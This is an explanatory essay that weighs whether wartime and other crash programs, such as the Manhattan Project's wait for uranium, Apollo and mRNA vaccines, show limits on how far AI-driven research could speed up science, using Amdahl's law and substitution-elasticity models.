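# Do wartime and other crash programs show how fast AI could accelerate science?

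## What crash programs were and why they matter to forecasts about AI

A crash program is a project to which a government or company gives exceptional money, people and priority to reach a technical goal as fast as possible. The best known are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969, and the effort that produced COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. These programs moved faster than ordinary research, but their staffs still spent long stretches waiting for material to accumulate, tests to finish or factories to start. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on science disagree about what those waits mean.

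Little Boy, the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima, illustrates the disagreement. It worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another to set off the explosion. Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, froze the design in February 1945. They trusted it enough to skip a full-scale test, according to *Final Bomb Design*, a US Department of Energy web history drawn from the official accounts. Carr (2020), in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, attributes that trust to tests of every component and to experiments on an apparatus called the Dragon machine, which proved that the explosive reaction would run. But the scientists lacked enriched uranium, in which most of the atoms are the rare isotope U-235. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced a few hundred grams of it a day.

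*Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025) reconstructs the schedule of uranium shipments from a volume of the project's secret history. By 4 March 1945 Oak Ridge had shipped 26.4 kilograms, or 41 percent of the 64 kilograms that the bomb contained. The total reached 64 kilograms 135 days later, on 17 July, and the bomb was dropped on 6 August. Faster production shortened this wait. Shipments rose from an average of about 200 grams a day over the winter to about 340 from late May, as the operators debugged their plants and more equipment came into use. At the winter rate the last 38 kilograms would have taken 188 days. Other groups at Los Alamos still had work to do on the plutonium bomb, a harder design that, unlike the uranium bomb, needed a test, and the Department of Energy describes a continuing shortage of physicists at the laboratory in late 1944.

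On one reading, the wait for uranium was a physical limit, and AI will run into similar ones. The Manhattan Project had about $2 billion, many of the best physicists alive and first claim on scarce goods, but its uranium bomb still could not be ready until Oak Ridge had enriched enough uranium. AI supplies thinking, and in the spring of 1945 more thinking about the gun design would not have made the bomb ready any sooner. People who take this view expect AI to speed up science until it reaches a step such as running a separation plant, an animal study or a clinical trial, which then sets the pace.

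The rival reading is that the wait reflected the limits of human thinking. No crash program had a thousand times the brainpower of an ordinary one. On this view, Oak Ridge was slow because a limited number of people, pressed for time, had picked its methods from several that nobody fully understood. Far more thinking might have found a better method, or got the plants running properly months earlier. It might also have led sooner to a bomb that needed less uranium, such as one with the mixed plutonium and uranium core that Wellerstein thinks would have replaced the gun design had the war gone on. People who take this view think past waits were long because ingenuity was limited, and they expect AI to shorten them.

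### The terms, on a small example

A concrete footbridge can help define the terms. Suppose an engineer designs it in ten days. Builders spend five days on the moulds and the steel, pour the concrete in one day, leave it to harden for 28 days and test it under load for two days. Meanwhile, a workshop uses the finished drawings to make the railings in 20 days. The bridge opens on day 46.

The engineer's share is *cognitive labor*, the thinking part of research and engineering, such as theory, design, planning and analysis, whether people or AI systems do it. Cement, steel, tools, energy, the builders' manual work and the elapsed days are *physical inputs*. The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, and its length is the shortest time the project can take. Here it runs from the drawings through the moulds, the pouring and the hardening to the load test. The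 railings are not on it, since they are ready on day 30 and sit in the yard for two weeks.

A *binding constraint* is the input or step that must be relaxed for a project to finish sooner; more of anything else would not help. Once the concrete is in the moulds, hardening is the binding constraint, and hiring ten more engineers to refine the drawings would not finish the bridge sooner. The *physical floor* of a step is the shortest time the laws of nature allow for it by a given method. The 28 days in the example may be longer than that floor, because the builder might be following custom or saving the cost of heating the concrete. A different cement would be a different *route* to the same bridge, with its own physical floor.

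Suppose the engineer now has unlimited cognitive labor. If it only makes the drawings instant, the bridge opens on day 36 instead of day 46. If it also leads to a cement that hardens in seven days, the load test ends on day 15, but the railings are not ready until day 20. The workshop, which had not been delaying the bridge before, becomes the bottleneck.

### What the programs did, and how large they were

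Exceptional funding lets managers do at the same time what they would normally do in turn. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that ran American military research, including the early work on the bomb, as a "crash innovation program". In May 1942 its scientists were studying five methods of making bomb material, without proof that any would work on a large scale. They proposed pilot plants for all five at once. Later the builders put up some of the full-size factories before they had learned much from the pilot plants. Because the war left no time for anything else, the agency mostly took basic science as given and concentrated on turning known principles into working equipment.

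Several famous crash programs needed little discovery. Rockoff (2016), in *U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate Change*, points out that the great wartime building projects relied on known technologies, with the Manhattan Project as the exception. Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced, show how fast a country can make more of something it already knows how to make, but they are weaker evidence of how fast it can do research.

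The Manhattan Project is the crash program whose size is easiest to establish. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) gives a peak of 125,310 employees, in June 1944, based on a once-secret personnel report. The great majority built and ran the plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. Los Alamos and its outposts employed a couple of thousand people at most. The Los Alamos figure understates the cognitive labor, because scientists and engineers also worked for the project in universities and company offices, but the people building and running the plants still far outnumbered those doing cognitive work.

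Rockoff puts the Manhattan Project's $2 billion cost at about 0.8 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 1945. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put the project's peak annual spending at 0.4 percent of GDP and Apollo's at 0.8 percent. The two Manhattan Project figures are compatible because Rockoff divides the total cost by a single year's GDP. Counts of peak staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Radiation Laboratory, which developed microwave radar, range from 3,500 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, its successor) to nearly 4,000 (MIT News) and over 4,000 (Gross and Sampat).

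| Program | Start and finish, with peak size | What people waited for last |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | September 1942 to August 1945; 125,310 employees (Wellerstein) | Enriched uranium for one bomb; plutonium and a tested design for the other |
| Microwave radar | November 1940 to December 1945; 3,500 to over 4,000 staff, close to $4 million a month (MIT Lincoln Laboratory) | Manufacture, installation and trained operators, with no single last step |
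| US penicillin | 1941 to 1945; 20 firms, $30 million of plant in all (Gross and Sampat) | Large production plants. Disputed: technical difficulty or firms' reluctance to invest |
| US synthetic rubber | 1942 to 1944 (Rockoff) | Plants for the rubber and its feedstock, after delays over the type of rubber and over patents |
| Liberty ships | 1941 to 1945 | Shipyard capacity. Disputed: how much the later speed owed to practice and how much to new equipment |
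| Hydrogen bomb | January 1950 (President Truman's order) to November 1952 (first full-scale test) | A design that would work, then the test device. Disputed: a missing idea or a lack of effort |
| Apollo | May 1961 to July 1969; 0.8 percent of GDP (Berg and Ho) | Flight tests of the spacecraft, above all the lunar lander |
| Human Genome Project | October 1990 to April 2003 | Sequencing output and the closing of gaps. Disputed: slow machines or the choice of method |
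| mRNA COVID-19 vaccines | January 2020 (virus genome published) to December 2020 (first US authorization) | Enough infections among trial volunteers to show protection, then doses |

The last delay in a crash program can be shorter than an earlier one. Synthetic rubber needed new plants, and engineers built them quickly. Standard Oil's plant for butadiene, the main feedstock, was running by May 1943, eight months after a presidential committee chose which rubber to make. According to Rockoff, officials had already lost time making that choice, and Standard Oil had caused further delay by pressing for recognition of its patents.

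Penicillin raises a similar difficulty. Gross and Sampat describe mass production as a distinct technical challenge, but they also report the allegation that companies put off building plants because chemists might soon synthesize the drug and make the plants worthless. If the allegation is true, part of the wait was for a business decision. Participants in the hydrogen bomb program disagreed about what delayed it. The physicist Edward Teller blamed half-hearted leadership at Los Alamos, while Hans Bethe, who had led its theorists during the war, replied that nobody had a workable idea before 1951. If Bethe was right, the program's longest wait was for cognitive labor.

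### "A century in a decade"

These cases usually bear on some version of the forecast that AI will accelerate science. In this forecast, AI systems take over the research work of scientists and engineers, in greater numbers and at greater speed than any human workforce could manage, and new technology arrives several times faster than it used to. The phrase "a century in a decade" comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper published by the research group Forethought. It means making, in ten years, the technological progress that the world would otherwise make by 2125 at roughly the pace of the last hundred years.

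To convey the scale, the paper replays the twentieth century at ten times its speed, starting in 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. Oak Ridge, which took 135 days to gather the rest of Little Boy's uranium, does so in less than two weeks. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

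That replay is only an illustration, and the forecast itself varies by field. It rests on the growth of AI research effort, which the paper puts at 25-fold or more a year, against about 4 percent for human researchers. The paper expects fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are costly or slow, as in particle physics and drug development. It acknowledges that some experiments must be done in sequence, that human drug trials are hard to speed up, and that the need for laboratory equipment and pilot plants would hold research back as thinking became plentiful.

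The paper answers that abundant cognitive labor would change how people use the scarce physical inputs. Millions of years' worth of research labor could go into choosing and designing the most informative experiments, simulation could replace some experiments, and money would go into building more laboratories and robots. Even after allowing for factors that would slow progress, the paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

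Policymakers have also proposed crash programs to build AI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Berg and Ho calculated that by the end of 2027, spending on the scale of Apollo would pay for a model trained with about 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They also warned of delays from steps that must be done in order. Engineers need trial runs at intermediate sizes before they risk the largest one, and those runs take time even if more money gets the chips sooner.

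A crash program is evidence about one project with one critical path, while "A century in a decade" concerns total progress across all fields. The paper uses this difference to defend its claim. It argues that even if medicine and particle physics stood still, the total could still reach a century's worth if mathematics, computing and the fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough.

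## The inference from crash programs, premise by premise

People who treat crash programs as a warning about AI seldom write the argument out in full. It has four steps:

1. Crash programs removed the limits of money, talent and priority.
2. What still took time was therefore physical.
3. Physical waits do not shrink with more thinking.
4. So AI-driven science will meet similar limits.

The conclusion could be true even if one of the steps is false. But if a step is weak, the programs support it less than their fame suggests, and the case has to rest on something else, such as direct evidence of how long particular experiments must take.

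### Ample money, first claim on goods and a shortage of physicists

Money came closest of the three limits to disappearing. According to Berg and Ho, the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost about $122 billion when scaled to today's American economy, and NASA's peak year during Apollo about $244 billion. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* gives a much smaller figure for the bomb, about $30 billion, because it adjusts the project's total cost for inflation but does not scale it to the size of the economy. Even that is more than peacetime science can usually get for one project. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993, when its cost had risen to $12 billion.

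The Manhattan Project held a AAA rating, which legally required suppliers to meet its needs first. Rockoff describes how, in the wider war economy, the government limited and then banned the manufacture of cars, refrigerators and other durable goods, and removed the risk of switching to war work by paying firms their costs plus a fee. Steel production then rose to a wartime peak of 1.8 times the 1939 rate. Aluminum production grew 6.9-fold and magnesium production 72-fold.

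The number of physicists was harder to increase than the output of magnesium. The United States had gained many of Europe's best scientists during the 1930s, and Martin and Halina write that the war let it conscript almost everyone with the most relevant talents into the bomb effort. But Los Alamos was still short of physicists in late 1944. A crash program could gather existing experts but could not train many new ones before the war ended. The programs were therefore limited by a shortage of talent, which AI might remove.

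### What projects pay for speed

Economists have studied since the 1960s how much more it costs to finish a project sooner. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reviews his work with M. J. Peck on weapons programs. They found that managers could shorten a program by assigning more talent, although each addition helped less than the one before. Managers could also start a later test before they had learned everything useful from the earlier one, or back several approaches at once so that at least one would succeed early. The planners of the atomic bomb expected each of their five methods of making bomb material to cost about $100 million, and they carried four into production.

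Scherer retells a numerical example by the economist Richard Nelson in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. The prototype has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million, and a 60 percent chance of revealing a poor one, which needs another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the expected time is 58 months and the expected cost is $90 million. With two, the chance of at least one good design rises to 64 percent, the expected time falls to 50.8 months, and the expected cost falls to $88 million. Further prototypes save more time but raise the cost.

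The same arithmetic gives about 42 months for five prototypes, and adding more can't bring the total below 40, because even a good design needs 20 months of prototype work followed by 20 months of development. Backing more approaches reduces the risk of picking a bad one but doesn't shorten the work on the best one. Engineers with perfect judgment could pick a good design at the outset and save 18 of the 58 months. Any larger saving would have to come from designing, building and flying faster.

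Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, had worked out a more general version. Suppose a team can try 60 approaches, each with a 1-in-20 chance of success, which gives about a 95 percent chance that at least one works. Running all 60 at once costs about three times as much, on average, as spreading them over 25 rounds, because with rounds an early success lets the team cancel the rest. It also prevents any trial from benefiting from the results of another. A researcher who works a thousand times faster than a human could still read the results of one round before choosing the next, but would have to wait for each round to finish.

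Evidence from real projects is thinner. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) examined the trade-off in 29 product innovations. Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977) estimated it for 20 projects that set up factories abroad with American technology. It found that haste was more expensive when nobody had commercialized the technology before and when the project was large, both of which were true of the Manhattan Project.

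General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, disagreed that speed costs more. He insisted in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. In Scherer and Peck's own diagram, speeding up a very slow project does lower its cost, because overhead adds up with each month of delay. The disagreement is hard to settle with data because, as Scherer noted in 1966, researchers can seldom repeat a project under controlled conditions. These studies make diminishing returns to haste plausible, but they don't show how much sooner a given program would have finished with ten times the staff.

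### Why a hundred researchers do less than a hundred times the work

One reason extra researchers are less productive is dilution, which happens when an employer who has already hired the best people must hire less able ones next. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) combined earnings data with a model in which workers choose whether to go into research. They conclude that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially as the research sector has grown. If they are right, this decline explains part of the fall in output per researcher, and ideas have become harder to find by less than the raw trend implies.

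The other problem is duplication, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls "stepping on toes". Two teams make the same discovery, or follow the same false lead, and the second team adds nothing.

Copies of a top AI researcher might escape dilution, since the thousandth copy would be as able as the first. They could still duplicate each other's work, perhaps more than people do, because copies with the same training and notes are likely to rank the options in the same order. In Scherer's example, each approach has a 5 percent chance of success, so 60 researchers who each try a different one have about a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If all 60 pick the same approach, the chance stays at 5 percent. A coordinator could fix this by assigning different approaches, and copies could share their findings faster than people do. Economists who model AI research still include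 a loss from working in parallel. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes an AI that perfectly replaces human researchers and runs in many copies, and still allows for this loss. So does *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that added researchers may duplicate each other's efforts or struggle to split up the most valuable work.

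### Waits that were not physical

Plentiful money, talent and priority do not show that a crash program's remaining delays were physical. That inference works by elimination, so it has to rule out every other non-physical cause of delay, and wrong choices, commercial interests, lawsuits, politics and ignorance all delayed wartime programs.

Before the war, people tried to persuade the tire companies to invest in synthetic rubber, but Rockoff explains that they failed because natural rubber was cheap. Later arguments over the type of rubber and over Standard Oil's patents caused more delay. The Big Inch pipeline, which carried Texas oil to the East Coast out of reach of German submarines, had none of these troubles. The government awarded the contracts in July 1942, workers laid the first pipe in August, and oil was flowing by February 1943.

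Legal disputes could easily have delayed wartime building. In December 1941 the Justice Department sued a group of oil and pipeline companies for up to $1.5 billion. The companies said they could not build for the war while facing such a penalty, and the government quickly settled on mild terms and postponed its other investigations until peace. Rockoff thinks many of the wartime projects would face consuming legal and political fights today, and that the unusual political consensus during the war limits the war's value as a model.

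A wait that was not physical is not necessarily one that AI could shorten.

| Kind of wait | Wartime example | Would more thinking have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | The type of synthetic rubber, which a committee chose in September 1942 | Probably, so far as the experts disagreed for want of analysis |
| Getting new equipment to work properly | Oak Ridge's separation plants in early 1945 | Partly, although operators had to run the plants to find some of the faults |
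| Settling a dispute | Standard Oil's patents and the suit against the pipeline companies | Very little |
| Letting a sound process run | Uranium separation in plants that already worked well | Only by leading to another route |

Most real waits combined physically necessary time with time that could have been cut. Better-run plants and additional equipment saved Oak Ridge 53 days on the last of Little Boy's uranium, so at least those days were not physically necessary. How many of the remaining 135 days were also avoidable depends on what a still better plant, or a different method, could have done.

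### An experiment that nobody has run

The claim that more thinking does not shorten physical waits can mean two things. If a "physical wait" is the shortest wait physically possible, the claim is true by definition but has little bearing on crash programs, whose waits may have been far longer than that. If it is any wait for material, machines or test results, the claim is about history and could be wrong. The argument about AI depends on the historical claim, and the history contains no good test of it.

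A good test would compare projects that differed enormously in cognitive labor and little else. The wartime laboratories were large for their day, but they drew on the same limited supply of scientists. A generous assumption is that a crash program had ten times the researchers it would have had in peacetime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold. Projects that differ by a factor of ten or less can't show what a factor of 600 would do. It might do almost nothing, because every project would soon be waiting on physical steps such as concrete hardening, or it might uncover ways to avoid those steps.

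Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applies the Lucas critique to forecasts about AI. The critique, which comes from economics, warns against assuming that an old pattern will hold after its causes change. In the decades after the war, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit the pattern by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation and the pattern shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that to predict the effect of a new policy, forecasters must model the motives and constraints that produce the pattern, because the pattern may depend on the old policy.

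Yudkowsky's example is Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Kurzweil's chart showed the trend continuing unchanged past the point where a cheap computer would match a billion human brains. Yudkowsky reasons that since human engineers produced that trend, faster engineers should produce a faster one. A mind running a million times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he finds it hard to believe that such minds would still need a year and a half for each new generation of chips.

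The same reasoning applies to Oak Ridge, whose 135 days depended on both the plants and the people who planned and ran them. But Yudkowsky applies his million-fold speed-up only to thinking that does not have to wait for the outside world, and a chip factory takes time to build however quickly its designers think. The thought experiment is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation from the past, but it hardly helps us estimate the new speed.

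The opposing tradition recommends the outside view, which means predicting how a project will go from how similar projects went, without reasoning from its details. Experiments support it in everyday cases. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture this year's plan, and adding detail to the plan makes their predictions more optimistic and less accurate. The economist Robin Hanson has argued along these lines with Yudkowsky for years. He says theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before relying on them for the distant future: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things."

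Yudkowsky replies that people who take the outside view cannot agree on which past cases count as similar. Hanson compares advanced AI with the rise of farming and industry, and Kurzweil compares it with Moore's Law. One online commenter classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. Crash programs raise the same difficulty, since someone could compare an AI-driven project with the Big Inch or with the decades-long search for a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky also says that the outside view should work less well on a case that differs more from the old ones than they differ from one another. AI research labor on a vast scale looks like such a case. He concedes, though, that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error.

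### A failure in the history of AI

An earlier crash program in AI shows how forecasters can go badly wrong when they trust a causal theory over precedent. *ARPA and SCI* reviews a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US Defense Department's research agency spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project helped the agency win the money. The agency promised machine intelligence, including self-driving vehicles and "expert systems", programs that reach decisions by applying thousands of hand-written rules.

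The planners had a plausible theory that a lack of computing power was holding back expert systems. The systems in use ran about 2,000 rules at 50 to 100 rules a second, and the planners aimed for 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. The fast computers arrived, but the expert systems did not grow to match. Writing the rules took too long (MYCIN, a well-known medical system, had taken 20 person-years for 475 rules), and large collections of rules led to an explosion of possible combinations. Computing power had been scarce, but these other problems were what limited the systems. The claim that abundant thinking will let scientists design around their physical waits relies on a similar assumption, and could be wrong in the same way.

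Later events favor the other side. The review contrasts expert systems with recent neural networks, which improve steadily with more computing power and data. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who explained that they had failed earlier because computers were thousands of times too slow, data sets were thousands of times too small, and some technical details were wrong. An engineer in 1990 who had seen a faster computer do little for AI could not have inferred what a computer thousands of times faster would do with a method able to use it. The initiative also helped to establish computers with many processors working in parallel, and a logistics system it funded reportedly saved the military more during the first Gulf War than the whole program had cost.

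### Which programs people remember

Lists of famous crash programs exaggerate what money and priority can achieve, because these programs became famous by reaching their goals. Such lists include Apollo and the Manhattan Project but rarely the Strategic Computing Initiative or the war on cancer. Rockoff counts the war on cancer among the many peacetime causes for which politicians have borrowed the language of wartime mobilization. President Nixon launched it in 1971, and it has improved treatment without ending the disease.

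These programs also began with unusually well-developed science behind them. Martin and Halina argue that the hard science behind the bomb was complete when the Manhattan Project started in 1942, after about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and that the remaining engineering problem was complicated but clearly defined. They regard a crash program in a field whose principles are unknown as a much riskier investment. They may understate how much was left to learn, since the project began with five unproven methods of making bomb material. But their broad point also holds for Apollo, which relied on a well-understood theory of rockets and orbits.

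Governments chose problems in which most of the discovery was done but most of the construction was not, so people on these projects spent much of their time waiting for construction. This selection makes the delays look more physical than those of science in general. In a field where nobody knows the principles, researchers spend more of their time looking for an idea. AI might shorten that search a great deal, or the search might depend on slow experiments, as it often does in cancer research. The failed programs leave both possibilities open, because they also had little cognitive labor compared with the amounts people now discuss for AI.

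### How much time the programs saved

Measuring how much a crash program accelerated a technology requires an estimate of when the technology would have arrived without the program. For the atomic bomb, the obvious comparisons are poor. Germany was nowhere near a working weapon when the war ended, but Martin and Halina point out that its project lacked the American project's concentration of talent, money and other advantages. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but its scientists had American designs from spies and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

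A program can also speed up one technology by taking people and materials from others. Rockoff cites the economist Alexander Field, who found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, did not jump during the war. This is a rough measure of technological progress, and some benefits of wartime research came later. Still, Field's finding suggests that a country can finish its chosen projects very quickly without its technology as a whole advancing much faster. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade requires technology as a whole to advance much faster.

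Berg and Ho estimate a speed-up with a method that readers can check, although their estimate concerns a future program to build AI. They assume three years of Apollo-scale spending, deduct a fifth for costs other than hardware, and multiply the rest by the amount of computation that a dollar of chips provides, which they assume grows by 30 percent a year. They find that the program would be about two years ahead of the existing trend. If the computation used for the largest models grows fourfold a year, a two-year lead requires 16 times as much of it. About one year of the lead would come from pooling chips that companies would have bought anyway.

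The method works because the computation used to train AI follows a fairly smooth trend, which can be used to estimate what would have happened without the program. There was no such trend for the first atomic bomb. Even for AI, the method measures computation rather than scientific progress, and a model trained with 16 times the computation may or may not bring scientific results two years early.

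### Thinking without factories

The last step of the argument, from crash programs to AI-driven science, has a weakness that favors sceptics, because crash programs had far more than cognitive labor. Most of the Manhattan Project's employees built or ran its plants. During the war, public and private investors together spent about $29 billion on factory buildings and equipment, some fourteen times the cost of the bomb project. Rockoff estimates that the same share of today's economy would be about $3 trillion. AI systems that can design an excellent separation plant would still need builders, steel and a government that stops other firms from using the steel.

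A crash program could order more furnaces as soon as its engineers knew what they wanted. A laboratory that gains a thousand AI researchers but keeps its old equipment may be waiting on that equipment within days. So AI-driven science could hit physical limits sooner than the wartime programs did, even if it has better ideas for getting past them.

Good ideas can attract money for equipment, but Berg and Ho's examples show that the results can be uneven. xAI built Colossus, a large cluster of AI chips, in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive. Power stations of more than three gigawatts have taken around five years. Berg and Ho still expect a national AI project to find enough electricity, because it could claim gas-fired capacity that companies already plan to install in 2027, or take power from existing plants under the Defense Production Act, which lets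 the US government direct private industry. That solution depends on the government using its legal powers, as it did in 1942.

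## How much speed extra thinking can buy

The simplest way to estimate how much extra thinking could speed up a crash program is to divide the program's time into design and waiting. Suppose a program spends 300 days on design and 700 days waiting for materials, machines and test results. If AI makes design 100 times faster, design takes 3 days, but the waiting still takes 700. The program finishes in 703 days instead of 1,000, about 1.4 times as fast.

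This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it. If a part takes a fraction f of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times faster. As s grows, f/s approaches zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). If design takes 30% of the time, that limit is 1.43, and making design 100 times faster already gives a speed-up of 1.42.

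Suppose the extra thinking also halves the waits, perhaps because it leads to a device that needs half as much scarce material. The program then takes 353 days, finishing 2.8 times as fast. Halving the waits alone would save 350 days, more than the 297 days saved by making design 100 times faster. To finish ten times as fast, in 100 days, the program would have to cut its waiting from 700 days to 97.

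Both sides of the argument about crash programs can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether extra thinking can shorten the 700 days. If it can't, even unlimited cognitive labor would make this program only 1.43 times as fast. If it can, the limit is higher, but Amdahl's law can't be used to calculate how much higher.

The example also leaves out that real programs do some design work while they wait for material. If the engineers do 200 of their 300 days of design while material accumulates, the program takes 800 days, and instant design would shorten it by only 100.

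### Thinking and equipment as partial substitutes

Amdahl's law leaves no room for trading one input against another. In practice, engineers who are short of test equipment can calculate more before each test, and engineers who are short of time to think can simply test more. Economists describe such trade-offs with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, C is cognitive labor and P is physical inputs. Each is a multiple of its level today, so all three start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the pace depends on thinking at the start. If a is 0.5, a 1 percent increase in thinking initially raises the pace by about half a percent. The exponent ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below 1 when ρ is negative.

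A negative ρ also limits the pace of research. C^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of C, so it shrinks toward zero as C grows. With unlimited thinking the first term vanishes, leaving Y = (1 − a)^(1/ρ)·P. If physical inputs stay at their present level and the weights are equal, the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. Amdahl's law is the case where ρ = −1. With a = 0.3 and C = 100, it gives a 1.42-fold speed-up, the same as in the 1,000-day program.

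| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Pace with 100,000 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.6 | 316 | none |

Tom Davidson used this function in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), an essay with almost the same title as the paper on AI copies discussed earlier. Davidson considered how fast AI software could improve if AI did the research while the stock of computer chips stayed the same. The research group Epoch AI had argued that the chips would soon limit progress, citing an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.4. Davidson calculates that this value would cap the speed-up at about sixfold. He puts the range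 of published estimates of ρ at −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap it at about twofold to 100-fold.

He also argues that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. The table supports this only roughly. The pace at ρ = −0.2 is a third of the pace at ρ = 0 when thinking has grown 1,000-fold, and a sixteenth when it has grown 100,000-fold.

### Why past data cannot settle the question

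Davidson points out that most of the evidence on ρ comes from firms and industries in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two. Over such a narrow range, very different values of ρ give similar predictions. With equal weights, doubling the thinking raises the pace by 33 percent if ρ is −1, 37 percent if it is −0.5, 40 percent if it is −0.2 and 41 percent if it is 0. Telling the last two apart would require measuring output to within about 1 percent, yet a ρ of −0.2 means that extra thinking can never raise the pace more than 32-fold, while a ρ of 0 implies no ceiling. Forecasts about AI concern thousandfold or millionfold increases, for which there are no data.

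Estimates of ρ also depend on how long people have to adjust. If a factory doubles its workforce overnight, the new workers get in the way of the old ones. Given several years, the owners can buy different machines and rearrange the work so that everyone is useful. The Stanford economist Charles Jones proposed in 2003 that this is why whole economies behave over long periods as if ρ were 0, while studies of shorter periods find negative values. Davidson suggests that AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks, in which case the long-run value of ρ would apply almost immediately.

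That is more plausible for software, where reorganizing mostly means writing different code, than for uranium enrichment. A better enrichment method would not have helped the Manhattan Project until someone had built a plant to use it. For a three- or four-year program that depends on new plants, the short-run value is probably the better guide, although a very good early choice of method could still change the whole schedule.

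A commenter on Davidson's essay raised a different problem, that the ceiling depends on where the calculation starts. If an AI company had all of today's computers but only one slow employee, the formula with a moderately negative ρ would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only a few times faster than that employee alone. Real AI companies already move far faster than that. The error comes from giving labor and computing equal weights when labor is plainly the scarce input.

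The same caution applies to crash programs, whose shortages changed from year to year. The weight on thinking was high at Los Alamos in late 1944, when physicists were scarce, and close to zero for the uranium bomb by the spring of 1945, when the only shortage was uranium. With ρ = −1, unlimited thinking multiplies the pace by 3.3 if the weight on thinking is 0.7 but by only 1.05 if it is 0.05, so the same program can give a hopeful or a discouraging estimate depending on the month.

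Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in manufacturing. Factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research might also be smarter and think faster than people. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that replacing every typical employee with someone as good as the best would make AI progress six times faster. As AI software becomes more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments. And researchers need only one route to succeed, so they will pick the one that depends least on the scarce input. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

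He is still cautious, putting the chance at 10 to 40 percent that AI software could improve within a year by the equivalent of 100,000 times more training computation, without new hardware. The argument about routes applies well to physical science, where the choice of method matters a great deal, but the argument about cheaper experiments applies poorly, because a better algorithm does not shorten a clinical trial.

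### Research as a list of tasks

Splitting research into thinking and physical inputs ignores the many tasks that machines already do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University represents research as a long list of tasks. People do some, and machines, from microscopes to AI systems, do the rest. Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the others. A parameter like ρ measures the third, and a value of −1 gives Amdahl's law.

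Jones assumes that machines and other non-labor costs take a third of the research budget, which is roughly what American and international statistics show. He then supposes that every machine becomes infinitely good at the tasks it already does. With the parameter at −1, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Part of this gain follows from Amdahl's law, since research would go 1.5 times as fast if a third of the work took no time. The laboratory also no longer has to pay for the machine tasks, so it spends the savings on the remaining ones, which then get 1.5 times the resources. Multiplying the two gives 2.25.

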